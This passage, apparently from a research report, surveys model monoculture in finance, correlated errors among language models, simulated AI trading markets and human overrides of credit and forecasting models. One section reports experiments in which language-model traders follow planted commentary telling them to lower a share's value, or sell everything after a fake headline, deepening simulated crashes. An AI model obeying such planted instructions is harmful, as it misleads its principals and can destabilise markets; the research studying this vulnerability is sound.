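In their 2008 follow-up paper, Khandani and Lo used records of individual trades to look for the traders who should have been buying. Market makers stand ready to buy when others want to sell, and earn a small profit when the price recovers. Stock exchanges appoint some market makers and require them to keep trading. But by 2007, hedge funds were doing much of this work at high speed, with no obligation to continue.

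To imitate these traders, Khandani and Lo simulated a strategy that buys shares after they fall and shorts them after they rise, over intervals of five minutes. It made money on most days that summer, but on Wednesday 8 August it lost an average of 0.19% on positions held for five minutes and 0.62% on those held for an hour. They conjecture that many high-speed traders stopped trading that day after losing money on the Monday and Tuesday. With fewer of them in the market, each forced sale would have moved prices further. A trader who could withstand more losses would have made a large profit by staying. Without the extra leverage, positions that followed the daily version of the strategy from Wednesday's close lost 4% the next day but were up 8.2% after five days.

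The trading records also suggest that the hurried selling came in a short burst on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the opening of the market until 1 p.m. Conditions had already worsened by 26 July, when a trade of a given size moved prices about 50% more than it had on 2 July.

All of this is inferred from simulated strategies. Khandani and Lo had no access to any fund's records, and in 2008 they still described their hypotheses as "speculative, tentative, and based solely on indirect evidence". In their first paper they assumed that some people in the industry knew what had happened, but by the second they suspected that even those directly involved had seen only part of it. The evidence that hurried selling caused the losses is fairly strong, since hurried selling explains both the pattern of losses and the rebound, but the evidence about who sold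 first, and why, is weak.

### When a better shared model leaves everyone worse off

Funds would find it hard to prevent another such week by agreeing to borrow less. If the others kept to the agreement, a crash would be less likely, and a fund that broke it would earn more than its competitors. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, found that a similar conflict can arise in the choice of a model, even without a crash.

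Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates by its own method or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly natural conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. Yet at that level, both firms would do better if neither used it.

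In a small example, one of three candidates is worth 1 to a firm and the other two are worth nothing. A firm's own method and the algorithm both produce rankings that follow the Mallows model, a standard formula in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's likelihood by a fixed number. That number is 2 for the firm's own method and 2.22 for the algorithm, so the firm's method puts the good candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table shows the expected value of a firm's hire.

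| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm uses its own ranking | 0.442 | 0.430 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 0.465 | 0.439 |

In both columns the figure in the bottom row is larger, so both firms choose the algorithm and get 0.439 each. If both had kept their own rankings, they would have got 0.442 each. The difference arises when the first firm picks the wrong person. A second firm with its own ranking then finds the good candidate among those remaining 73% of the time, while one using the shared algorithm relies on the same list that led to the first mistake and succeeds only 69% of the time.

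The loss here is less than 1%, and it is also small in some of Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples. In one, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another, the loss is about 4%. Under some assumptions about the errors, sharing the algorithm has no effect, and under others a firm does better to share it. They also constructed cases in which the loss is severe, but these include candidates who cost a firm more than they produce.

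In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show that the damage is limited in a more general version of the model. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg wrote the 2021 paper.) If no candidate has negative value, the best possible arrangement is never more than twice as good as the one that self-interested firms reach, a result they call "rather reassuring". But the result assumes that rankings are at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. If a ranking violates this badly enough, the loss has no limit. Changed conditions could break that assumption. The airline's model was roughly at the point of violating it in 2020, when its AUC fell to 50%.

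### Who gains from a shared model

Applicants may prefer monoculture, in which firms all use the same algorithm to evaluate them. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, modelled a market with many firms and a fixed number of jobs. An applicant who scores well on a shared algorithm scores well at every firm and can accept the offer she likes best, whereas with separate evaluations she may get an offer only from her fifteenth choice. The same number of people end up without a job either way, so applicants are better off on average with the shared algorithm.

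Firms are worse off when they all use the same algorithm, because many independent evaluations together pick out the best applicants almost perfectly, even if each evaluation is poor. Some applicants lose too, mainly strong ones the algorithm underrates, whom some firm would almost certainly have hired if firms had evaluated them independently. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) adds that inequality can rise if evaluations are more closely correlated for one group than for another.

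The fixed number of jobs matters, and it does not carry over neatly to credit, because a bank can lend to everyone who passes its test. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of good borrowers. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten refuse the same good borrower is about 1 in 10 million, compared with 20% if they share a model. If each lender also wrongly accepts 5% of bad borrowers, a bad borrower who applies to all ten has a 40% chance of getting at least one loan when errors are independent, compared with 5% under a shared model. Monoculture in lending would therefore shut out more good borrowers but also stop more bad ones.

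Raghavan has since reassessed the case against monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that monoculture is "less problematic than its critics have supposed". They reject the objection that it excludes more people, though their argument is again mostly about hiring, where the number of jobs is fixed. They accept that a single algorithm misses information that several different ones would capture, but point out that everybody could use an ensemble of those algorithms. It is unclear whether firms could do this in practice.

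An ensemble would be a good way to reduce shared errors in hiring, but it could worsen the problem of similar positions among hedge funds. If every fund traded on the same excellent ensemble, their forecasts would improve, but they would all own the same shares when one of them had to sell.

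## How far today's language models make the same mistakes

Ten banks could each choose a different language model, but this would protect them only if the models made different mistakes. Researchers have found a good deal of overlap in models' exam answers, forecasts and simulated trades, even between rival companies' models. It is less clear whether that overlap could produce anything like August 2007, because the evidence on how AI traders affect one another comes almost entirely from small simulations.

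### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

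When two models both answered a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

These figures do not measure how often two models are wrong on the same question. Suppose two models each misread 100 of the 1,000 clauses in a set of contracts. If their errors are independent, both will misread about ten of the same clauses, and at Helm's 60% rate they will misread about six of those in the same way. If both misread the same 100 clauses, they will misread about 60 in the same way.

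When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they were more accurate overall. Kim and colleagues' equation, fitted to Helm data, estimates that two models from different companies match on 52% of these questions if both are one standard deviation below average accuracy, and on 74% if both are one above. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard.

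Part of this pattern may come from the questions. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will all give the correct answer and the leaderboard will count it as a shared mistake. Such questions make up a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others, to people as well as models, so we should expect models to agree on wrong answers more often than if they chose among them at random. More accurate models also have fewer mistakes to share, since two models each wrong 5% of the time can be wrong together on at most 5% of questions.

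Shared errors make it harder for one model to check another. Kim and colleagues used some of the most accurate models to grade the others' answers, and each grader overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. A bank that uses one company's model to check another's may therefore catch fewer errors than it expects.

They also simulated hiring with real résumés, letting each firm interview the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen model. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so every firm was right to reject them.

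### Ten forecasters that are worth 1.4

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, repeat the claim that ten AI forecasters are worth about 1.4 independent ones. The claim comes from a workshop paper by Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, in which the ten forecasters were copies of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. In each trial, the copies bet against one another on 50 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer.

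The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70. Putting this into the formula for the number of independent models that N correlated ones are worth gives

n = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70) = 1.4

The ceiling, 1/ρ, is also about 1.4, so adding copies barely helps. Begin and colleagues checked this with groups of 5 to 40 copies, and the measured value stayed between 1.4 and 1.5. The market of ten copies got 67.6% of the questions right and a single copy got 70.2%, a difference well within the margin of error.

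Copies of one model unsurprisingly agree. For banks with different suppliers, the correlation between model families is more useful. Begin and colleagues measured this correlation for four small models from different companies. They also gave copies of one model different roles, such as a sceptic or a subject expert.

| Ten forecasters | Error correlation | Independent forecasters they are worth |
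| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies of Mistral 7B, the most uniform of the four | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| Copies of one model, average of the four | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Copies of Llama 3.1 8B in different roles | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Models that are each from a different family | 0.40 | 2.2 |

The bottom row applies the correlation between model families to ten models, although the experiment had only four families. Assigning different roles reduced the overlap in mistakes almost as much as using different companies' models did, and would be a simple alternative if it also works on harder tasks.

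Training on human preferences seems to cause much of the similarity. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same model before and after this training. The error correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for a model with 8 billion weights, and from 0.47 to 0.75 for one with 70 billion. This is better evidence about causes than a comparison of finished models, which differ in many ways at once. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, so the correlations may be higher than on ordinary questions.

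### Do forecasters pick up the models' errors?

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The questions came from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three act as a single forecaster with some noise.

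This conclusion is too strong. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Every forecaster faces the same outcome, so errors measured this way are correlated even between people who have nothing in common. If two people picked random numbers between 40% and 60%, and half the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.99. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault.

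*TimeSeek* (2026) compares models with a market of human and automated traders. The correlation between the size of a model's error and the size of the market's error on the same question was only 0.19 to 0.41, so models and markets seem to make large errors on partly different questions.

Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he compared the Metaculus community's forecast shortly before the launch with its forecast about three months later. The forecasts had moved slightly towards the models' answers, but they had also moved towards the truth. After allowing for that, he found no clear effect of the models on the forecasts.

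The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Three months was also a short time for habits to change, and the models in the study came out later than the version of ChatGPT that people were using. Metaculus forecasters are also unlikely to copy a chatbot, because their combined forecasts were far more accurate than those of any of the three models. Spiro describes the danger as "built but not yet activated", but the evidence for "not yet activated" is mostly a failure to detect an effect.

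### AI traders in a simulated market

Andrew Lo, who co-wrote the studies of August 2007, later co-wrote *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* with Ross, So and colleagues (2026). They gave seven language models 64 descriptions of a market and asked the models how they would trade. The descriptions varied in the gap between a share's price and its estimated value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the analysts' opinions.

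A good trader buys when a share's price is below its value, so it is no cause for concern if the models all do this. Ross and colleagues therefore fitted a straight line relating each model's trades to the gap between price and value, and compared only the differences between the actual trades and those the line predicted. These differences would be correlated if, for example, two models both bought less than their lines predicted whenever analysts were gloomy.

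The correlation was higher between more capable models, whether the researchers measured capability with a general knowledge and reasoning exam or with people's votes for the better of two chatbot answers. Whether two models came from the same company made no detectable difference. The variance of one model's remainder was 0.021, and averaging any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010. This implies a correlation of about 0.48, so averaging many models can reduce the variance only about as much as averaging two independent models would.

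There are reasons to be cautious about the link with capability. Seven models make 21 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, since one unusual model affects six of them. The remainders may also include sensible reactions to trends or volatility that a straight line cannot capture, in which case better models would agree because they are right. A higher correlation also does not necessarily mean more risk. The variance that remains after averaging many models is ρσ², so if ρ rises from 0.3 to 0.6 while better reasoning halves σ², that variance stays the same.

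Ross and colleagues then built a market for a single share. Its true value started at $100, jumped to $120 a third of the way through, and fell to $90 after two-thirds. Some traders were copies of one language model, which saw a slightly noisy estimate of the true value. The rest bought and sold at random. The price rose or fell according to the balance of their orders. The researchers ran each version five times and measured the tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value.

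The price tracked the true value better when there were more AI traders. In markets with only AI traders, the tracking error was $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three but traded the most cautiously, so it corrected the price more slowly. All three did better than random traders, but that is easy for any trader with an estimate of the right price.

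In the next experiment, every AI trader read the same eight pieces of commentary in each round. When the commentary mixed ordinary good and bad news, the models still moved the price towards the true value. In the other version, the traders read in all eight pieces that the estimate of the share's value was 25–30% too high and that they should use a lower one. The tracking error then rose with the number of AI traders, and in markets with only AI traders it was five to seven times the random-trading baseline.

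When the true value rose to $120, a model that relied on the misleading commentary would have valued the share at between $84 and $96, so it would have sold at $100 when it should have bought. Every order moved the price in the right direction when the commentary was ordinary, but only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did when it was misleading.

The researchers wrote the commentary themselves and ran each version only three times. Because the commentary included an instruction, the experiment partly tests whether models follow instructions, and a more capable model may simply be more likely to follow them. A human trader given the same instruction by an employer might have made the same trades.

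Each market also contained only one kind of AI trader, so the experiment cannot show directly whether a mixture would have been safer. A mixture would probably not have helped much, since all three models followed the commentary to some extent. The researchers did not vary how similarly the traders behaved either, so the experiment does not test whether the higher correlation between capable models is itself dangerous.

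Wang and Saxena found a similar weakness in three newer models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google. Each sold its whole holding after reading one fake headline. They also sold after reading the hoax press release that cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. In a simulated market with 400 traders that behaved like these models, one fake headline caused a crash in every run.

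Another version of the simulation had no false news. Adding 400 traders whose model sold as prices fell deepened a crash the size of the one in May 2010, when US share prices briefly plunged, from 9.2% to 17.3%. This is closer to August 2007, because the traders responded to price falls that other traders' sales had helped to cause. But in these simulations each trader sold everything in one order, and all the orders arrived at almost the same time. Real funds might sell more slowly, or have limits that prevent such a sale.

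### AI traders that did not follow the crowd

Experiments by two Federal Reserve economists seem to point the other way. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeated a 2009 experiment on herding, which means ignoring your own information to follow other traders. It replaced the original 32 finance professionals with four language models, the newest of which was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

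In the experiment, traders deal in an asset that starts at a price of 50 and may turn out to be worth 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal about its value that is right 70% of the time, sees what earlier traders did, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. In the simpler version, traders do best by following their own signals. The professionals did so in 46% of decisions and the AI traders in 61%. The AI traders never herded.

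The second version adds a chance that nothing has happened to the asset's value. This makes the price respond too slowly to trades, so following the crowd is sometimes profitable. Hansen and Lee reported detailed results in June 2026, including a test with added guidance on how to maximise profit.

| Share of decisions in the second version | Finance professionals | AI traders | AI traders with guidance on profit |
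| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed their own signal | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Herded when it was profitable | 4% | 0% | 47% |
| Herded when it was not | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Without the guidance, the AI traders missed every chance to profit by following the crowd. In one case, four of the six earlier traders had bought and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 decided to sell if its signal was unfavourable, because it calculated that the asset would then have a 30% chance of being worth 100, and so an expected value of 30. But the earlier purchases were also evidence, and taking them into account raised the expected value to 83. Three of the four models followed their own signals in every decision in this version, and the fourth did so 89% of the time. The models nearly all neglected the same evidence, even though they did not imitate one another's trades.

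The traders in Hansen and Lee's study reasoned in the same way but made different trades because they received different signals. In Ross and colleagues' market, every trader also read the same commentary, so they made the same trades. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Hansen and Lee say they did not focus on the risk from many firms using the same model.

The guidance on profit also weakens the reassuring reading, because it raised the AI traders' average expected payoff from 3.8 to 15. A firm that wanted to make money would therefore have good reason to include something like it. Herding of this kind can help prices reflect what traders know, but it can also make many of them sell at once. The models also did worse when the researchers used red for good news and green for bad, with the share of decisions that followed the signal falling from 99% to 51%.

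Other experiments find that groups of AI agents can destabilise one another. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) put agents in settings such as a bank run, where it makes sense to withdraw money if enough others are about to do the same. It found coordination failures in several model families. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) also reports herding among agents.

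Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, that nobody has tested which behaviour dominates in live markets. Economists have standard measures of herding, but none of the studies they surveyed had applied them to AI agents trading in a real market.

### Choosing models that fail differently

If two companies' models can be as alike as two from the same company, buyers need a better way to tell which ones will fail separately. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) proposes a method that needs only samples of the models' writing. The researchers collected 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed pairs of responses with a program that exploits repeated patterns. If two responses compress much better together than apart, they share patterns.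 They then removed the effect of each response's length and mix of characters, leaving a measure of how similarly the models arrange what they write.

Models that were less alike on this measure chose the same wrong answer less often on all ten sets of test questions. The average correlation between difference on this measure and shared errors was −0.22, after allowing for the models' accuracy and how similar their responses were in meaning. It shrank to between −0.11 and −0.13 with better measures of meaning. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors after allowing for this measure. Two chatbots can say different things and still tend to fail on the same questions, so a buyer who compares them by reading their answers could miss this.

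Tieman and Markou picked groups of five models that differed most on their measure and took a majority vote on each question. These groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, modestly fewer than the 12.7 from other groups of similar ability. The test is stricter than Kim and colleagues' comparison with random choice because it accounts for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. But the models were answering questions with fixed answers, not trading.

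### Which remedies worked in a model of synchronised selling

Better votes do not help if every trader has to sell at once. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates AI advisers that manage savings for many clients, using the price history of 20 large US companies. Each adviser predicts which shares will do well. Many also follow risk rules that make them sell automatically when prices become volatile or a client has lost more than 15%. The advisers are simple programs rather than language models, but Kohli based the similarity of their predictions on Ross and colleagues' estimate of 0.48.

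In the main version, the advisers manage 5% of the market, and one company supplies the AI for about 80% of them, which matches one company's share of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. Together, the advisers' views then count as the views of only about two independent investors. Kohli measured the severity of a sell-off by how far the advisers' own trades would push down the whole market over five days, using the fall that would be exceeded only 1% of the time. Kohli also tested several remedies.

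| Remedy | Change in the severity of a sell-off |
| --- | --- |
| Ten AI suppliers with equal shares | No detectable change |
| Much more personalised views | 6% worse |
| A large amount of random noise in each adviser's views | 12% worse |
| Spreading each sale over five days | 24% better |
| A cap on the advisers' trading on days of heavy activity | 35% better |
| Different settings for each client's risk rules | 52% better |
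| The last three together | 63% better |

Using more suppliers made no difference because the advisers' views mainly moved money between shares. The risk rules, which responded to the same volatility at the same time, caused the sales that pulled down the whole market. This resembles Khandani and Lo's account of August 2007, in which losses and borrowing limits forced funds to sell regardless of what their methods recommended.

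Having many suppliers did help when only one of them failed. When false information reached only one supplier's advisers, the market fell by 1.05% if that supplier served 80% of all advisers, but by 0.19% if it was one of ten equal suppliers. When the false information reached every supplier, the market fell by about 1.2% in both cases. A bank worried about a fault or an attack at one AI company therefore has a good reason to want alternatives, even if they would not prevent a general sell-off.

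Kohli also replayed past crashes with AI advisers managing 10% of the market. The advisers deepened the 39.7% fall of 2020 by 8.6 percentage points. Combining the three remedies reduced this extra fall to 2.5 points, with a wide margin of error. In 2008, when prices fell more slowly, the advisers sold early and bought back before prices reached their low, so the low was 1.5 points shallower.

The finding that more suppliers do not help depends heavily on the simulation's design. In Kohli's simulation, the risk rules are separate from the AI and work the same way whichever company supplies it. In Wang and Saxena's work, the decision to sell everything came from the language models themselves. If real AI advisers could also make that decision, the choice of model could affect sales across the whole market. The case for varying the risk rules is stronger because it does not depend on how language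 models reason, but nobody has yet tested this approach on real AI advisers.

### What supervisors have said

In 2025, Cecchetti and colleagues put similarity between models third in a speculative list of AI risks they drew up for the ESRB. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from major economies, had already raised the concern in 2024. According to Hansen and Lee's summary, the FSB warned that widespread use of AI could lead firms to model markets in similar ways, making prices move together more. Both warnings are arguments about what may happen, but Kim and colleagues' measurements support the premise that different models share errors.

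Hansen and Lee cite the Bank of England's April 2025 report on AI and financial stability for the risk that firms will depend on a few suppliers. Kohli cites an estimate that three companies received 88% of what businesses spent on access to language models in late 2025. But the claim that this dependence could lead to a market-wide sell-off is an argument rather than a finding, and Kohli's own simulation does not support it.

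The Bank warned in mid-2026 that autonomous AI agents could trigger a market meltdown, according to Wang and Saxena. The warning was about the future, since Breeden noted that trading firms mostly keep such AI to lower-risk tasks. Small investors may be moving faster. Wang and Saxena report that Robinhood, a US trading app, had more than 150,000 accounts for AI agents by September 2026. In June, Democrats on the US House committee that oversees finance sent 13 questions about correlated trading by AI agents to the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the country's main market regulator.

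Supervisors could rely less on argument if they collected data on the AI agents' combined trades. Kohli proposes that trading platforms report only totals, with a little random noise added to protect clients' privacy. Across 240 simulated markets, an index combining those totals with price movements and the effect of trades on prices accounted for 56% of the variation in how severe later sell-offs were. The concentration of AI suppliers, which is much easier to measure, accounted for none of it.

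## What happened when people overrode financial models

A person can know that conditions have changed before a model's data show it. In March 2020, for example, anyone who read the news had information that was missing from every credit model's data. Banks, companies and central banks therefore let staff override models. Researchers have measured the results of some of these overrides and found that some improved on the model, while others made a bad estimate worse.

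### Kinds of override and how to measure their value

The narrowest kind of override changes one decision. *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, by Chen, Cheng and colleagues, studies a finance company where an AI model processes every small-business loan application and a loan officer makes the final decision. An overlay, like the €1.8 million that the lender's managers would add to its reserves, is broader. A firm can also stop acting on the model's output altogether, as the hedge funds that closed their positions in August 2007 nearly did.

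To find out whether an override helped, compare the model's error with the adjusted error on the same case:

value of the override = |model's figure − outcome| − |adjusted figure − outcome|

If a model forecasts sales of 1,000, a manager raises the forecast to 1,100 and the company sells 950, the model's error is 50 and the manager's is 150. The override increased the error by 100, so its value is −100.

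In lending, it is often impossible to know what would have happened without an override, because nobody learns whether rejected borrowers, such as the applicants Upstart's model turned away, would have repaid. An experiment can help by letting a random half of lenders override the model, so that the other half's results show roughly what would have happened without overrides. A firm that abandons a model can also keep running it in the background and score its predictions, which costs very little.

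### Raising and lowering sales forecasts

The largest body of evidence comes from companies that forecast demand for their products. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer. At each company, software projected sales from past figures, and staff then adjusted some projections to account for things the software had no data on, such as an upcoming promotion.

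The table gives results from *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study. Errors are percentages of actual sales.

| Forecasts that staff | Number | Model's average error | Average error after adjustment | Model's median error | Median error after adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raised, manufacturers | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
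| Lowered, manufacturers | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Raised, retailer | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Lowered, retailer | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

The forecasts that the manufacturers raised had an average error of 39.6%, while the software alone would have had an average error of 29.1% on the same cases. Comparing the raised forecasts with the 3,174 that the manufacturers left alone, which had an average error of 60.5%, would wrongly suggest that raising forecasts worked well.

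Lowering a forecast improved accuracy on every measure. Raising one slightly reduced the manufacturers' typical error but greatly increased their average error, so a minority of very large mistakes caused the increase. This is partly because a forecast can be too low by at most 100% of actual sales but too high by any amount. Staff also got the direction wrong more often when they raised forecasts (34% of the time) than when they lowered them (28%). Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, blame optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing.

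The retailer's results look worse than they were because its staff were often estimating how much stock they needed to almost never run out, which is higher than expected sales. But they called both figures "forecasts", so another manager could easily have mistaken one for the other.

Large adjustments did better than small ones. Among the manufacturers' upward adjustments, the larger half went in the right direction 74% of the time and the smaller half 55%, barely better than chance. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that people make a large change only when they have a good reason, because senior managers may ask about it later. Small changes also took up a lot of time. The pharmaceutical company among the four held 17 forecast review meetings a month.

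Adjustments reduced the manufacturers' average error by 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin write that a ban on raising forecasts would have increased the reduction to over 20 points, but that figure seems to cover only the forecasts that staff lowered. Averaged over all adjusted forecasts, as the 3.6 points are, the reduction would be about 9 points. A ban would also be impractical because staff couldn't raise forecasts for promotions, which do increase sales.

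### Lenders with a slider

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a randomised experiment on discretion in lending. The lenders were 428 suppliers that let business customers pay later. They all used a credit-scoring company whose neural network recommended how much credit to give each customer. In December 2018, half of the suppliers got an on-screen slider that let them raise or lower the recommended amount, and were told to use their expertise and private information.

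The researchers fixed each supplier's December mix of customers and tracked how those customers paid over the next two months. Late payments fell 13% more in the slider group than in the control group, even though the slider group had moved credit away from the customers the model rated safest. The suppliers had mostly used the slider to make a few large increases and many small cuts, which left their total lending about the same.

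Nearly all of the improvement came from private firms with no social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private firms that used social media. This fits the idea that people help when they have information the model can't access. The suppliers' notes contain examples, including a customer that promised to pay eventually because the supplier had given it generous terms from the start. Rajan and colleagues would call this soft information, which is the kind subprime lenders stopped collecting.

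The slider made payment worse among customers that many suppliers were competing for. The slider group's sales orders also grew 68% more than the control group's, so some suppliers may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business. That choice would be a mistake by the standard of a model that predicts only late payment, but not necessarily by the supplier's.

The experiment lasted only two months, and those months were calm. The control group could also depart from the model to some extent, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. Costello and colleagues did not preregister the subgroups, although they based their choice on earlier theory and checked it with a separate statistical method.

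*Rise of the Machines*, by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, reports another randomised experiment, at a large US car lender that introduced automated underwriting. According to CUInsight's *A tale of two intelligences*, the experiment covered 2 million loan applications in 40 states, and the loans that the machine approved did better than those that people approved. This is compatible with the suppliers' result, because the suppliers adjusted the model's recommendation where they thought they knew better, whereas the car lender's experiment compared a machine's underwriting with a person's.

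### How analysts enlarged the AAA portion of CDOs

The rating agencies' models for CDOs relied on bad estimates of correlation, so an analyst with good judgement could have improved the ratings by making them stricter. Griffin and Tang found in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2009) that analysts usually made them more lenient. They used one agency's data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, including the agency's own model output for each.

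The model simulated losses on the pool of debts and found a level that losses should almost never exceed. If the chance of losing more than 30% of the pool was small enough for an AAA rating, the remaining 70% could be AAA. Griffin and Tang defined the adjustment as

adjustment = share of the CDO actually rated AAA − share the model allowed

On average, the model allowed 63.4% of a CDO to be rated AAA, and the actual share was 75.5%, an adjustment of 12.1 percentage points. On a $500 million CDO, that is about $60 million of extra AAA bonds. The adjustment was upward in 84% of cases.

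The riskiest CDOs received the largest upward adjustments. In the fifth of CDOs where the model allowed the smallest AAA portion, that portion was 42.6%, and the adjustment added 26.8 percentage points. In the fifth where the model allowed the largest, the average adjustment was close to zero. As a result, CDOs with quite different risks ended up with AAA portions of similar size.

The agencies had said they considered features outside their models, such as the manager's experience or insurance on the bonds. These could have been good reasons for an override, but Griffin and Tang found they accounted for almost none of the variation in adjustments. Deals with more extra collateral got smaller adjustments, when it should have led to larger ones.

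CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely, even after Griffin and Tang controlled for the type of CDO and the year of issue. Their estimates with the most controls imply that an average-sized adjustment raised the odds of a more severe downgrade by about a quarter. If analysts had been adding useful information, larger adjustments should not have been followed by worse downgrades.

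However, the adjustments do not explain most of the disaster. CDOs built from asset-backed securities, mostly mortgage bonds, had the smallest average adjustment, at 8.1 points. Yet 79% of their AAA tranches had been downgraded by July 2009, compared with 30% for CDOs built from company loans, which had an average adjustment of 16 points. The model's own figure for the mortgage deals was already far too generous, and the override made it somewhat worse.

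Staff had also loosened the AAA standard inside the model. Before April 2007, the agency entered a higher default probability for AAA than the one it had published, so more than nine in ten AAA tranches met only its published standard for AA, one grade lower. Griffin and Tang estimate that the bonds rated AAA would have averaged BBB if the agency had followed both its model and its published standards. They put the difference in value at $86 billion across the 916 deals.

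Agencies had a motive to rate generously. A CDO's documents usually required certain minimum ratings for the sale to go ahead, and a bank that disliked an agency's rating could pay a small fee and try another. In a later paper, *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013), Griffin, Tang and Jordan Nickerson found that agencies adjusted their ratings upwards when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P also defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them.

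### Loan-loss overlays since 2020

Banks that follow the accounting standard IFRS 9 must set aside reserves for expected losses, including on loans that borrowers are still repaying. In 2020 their models had no data on lockdowns, so many banks added overlays, which are adjustments to a model's output based on human judgement. The Bank of England (2021) reported that adjustments of all kinds increased UK banks' modelled losses by about 21% at June 2021.

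Banks kept using overlays after the pandemic faded. The ECB's *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024) covers reviews of 51 banks in 2022 and again a year later, after energy shortages, inflation and war had given the banks new reasons to distrust their data. Overlays still made up about a quarter of reserves on performing loans, with no downward trend. The share ranged across banks from zero to well above 70%, according to a 2023 ECB blog post.

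Most of the losses that banks prepared for in 2020 did not arrive in 2021. Mazars' *Financial reporting of European banks in the context of Covid-19* (2021) compares 26 banks, whose loss reserves had grown by 28% on average in 2020. In the first half of 2021, their charges for new losses fell by 86%, and nine banks had negative charges, meaning they released more from their reserves than they added. In *Banks' credit risk management and IFRS 9 provisioning during the COVID-19 crisis*, McCaul (2021) reported that almost 40% of the banks under ECB supervision had negative charges in the same six months. Bad loans had fallen to 2.3% of all loans, well below their level before the pandemic, though partly because banks had sold or written off old ones.

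These figures are not enough to conclude that the overlays were a mistake, because they cover all reserves and do not show whether the models or the overlays were too high. EY's *IFRS 9 ECL benchmark* shows that banks largely kept their overlays through 2021, even as some released other reserves. McCaul also warned that government support could be hiding losses still to come. One mild year is also weak evidence of how large a reserve should be for a severe recession.

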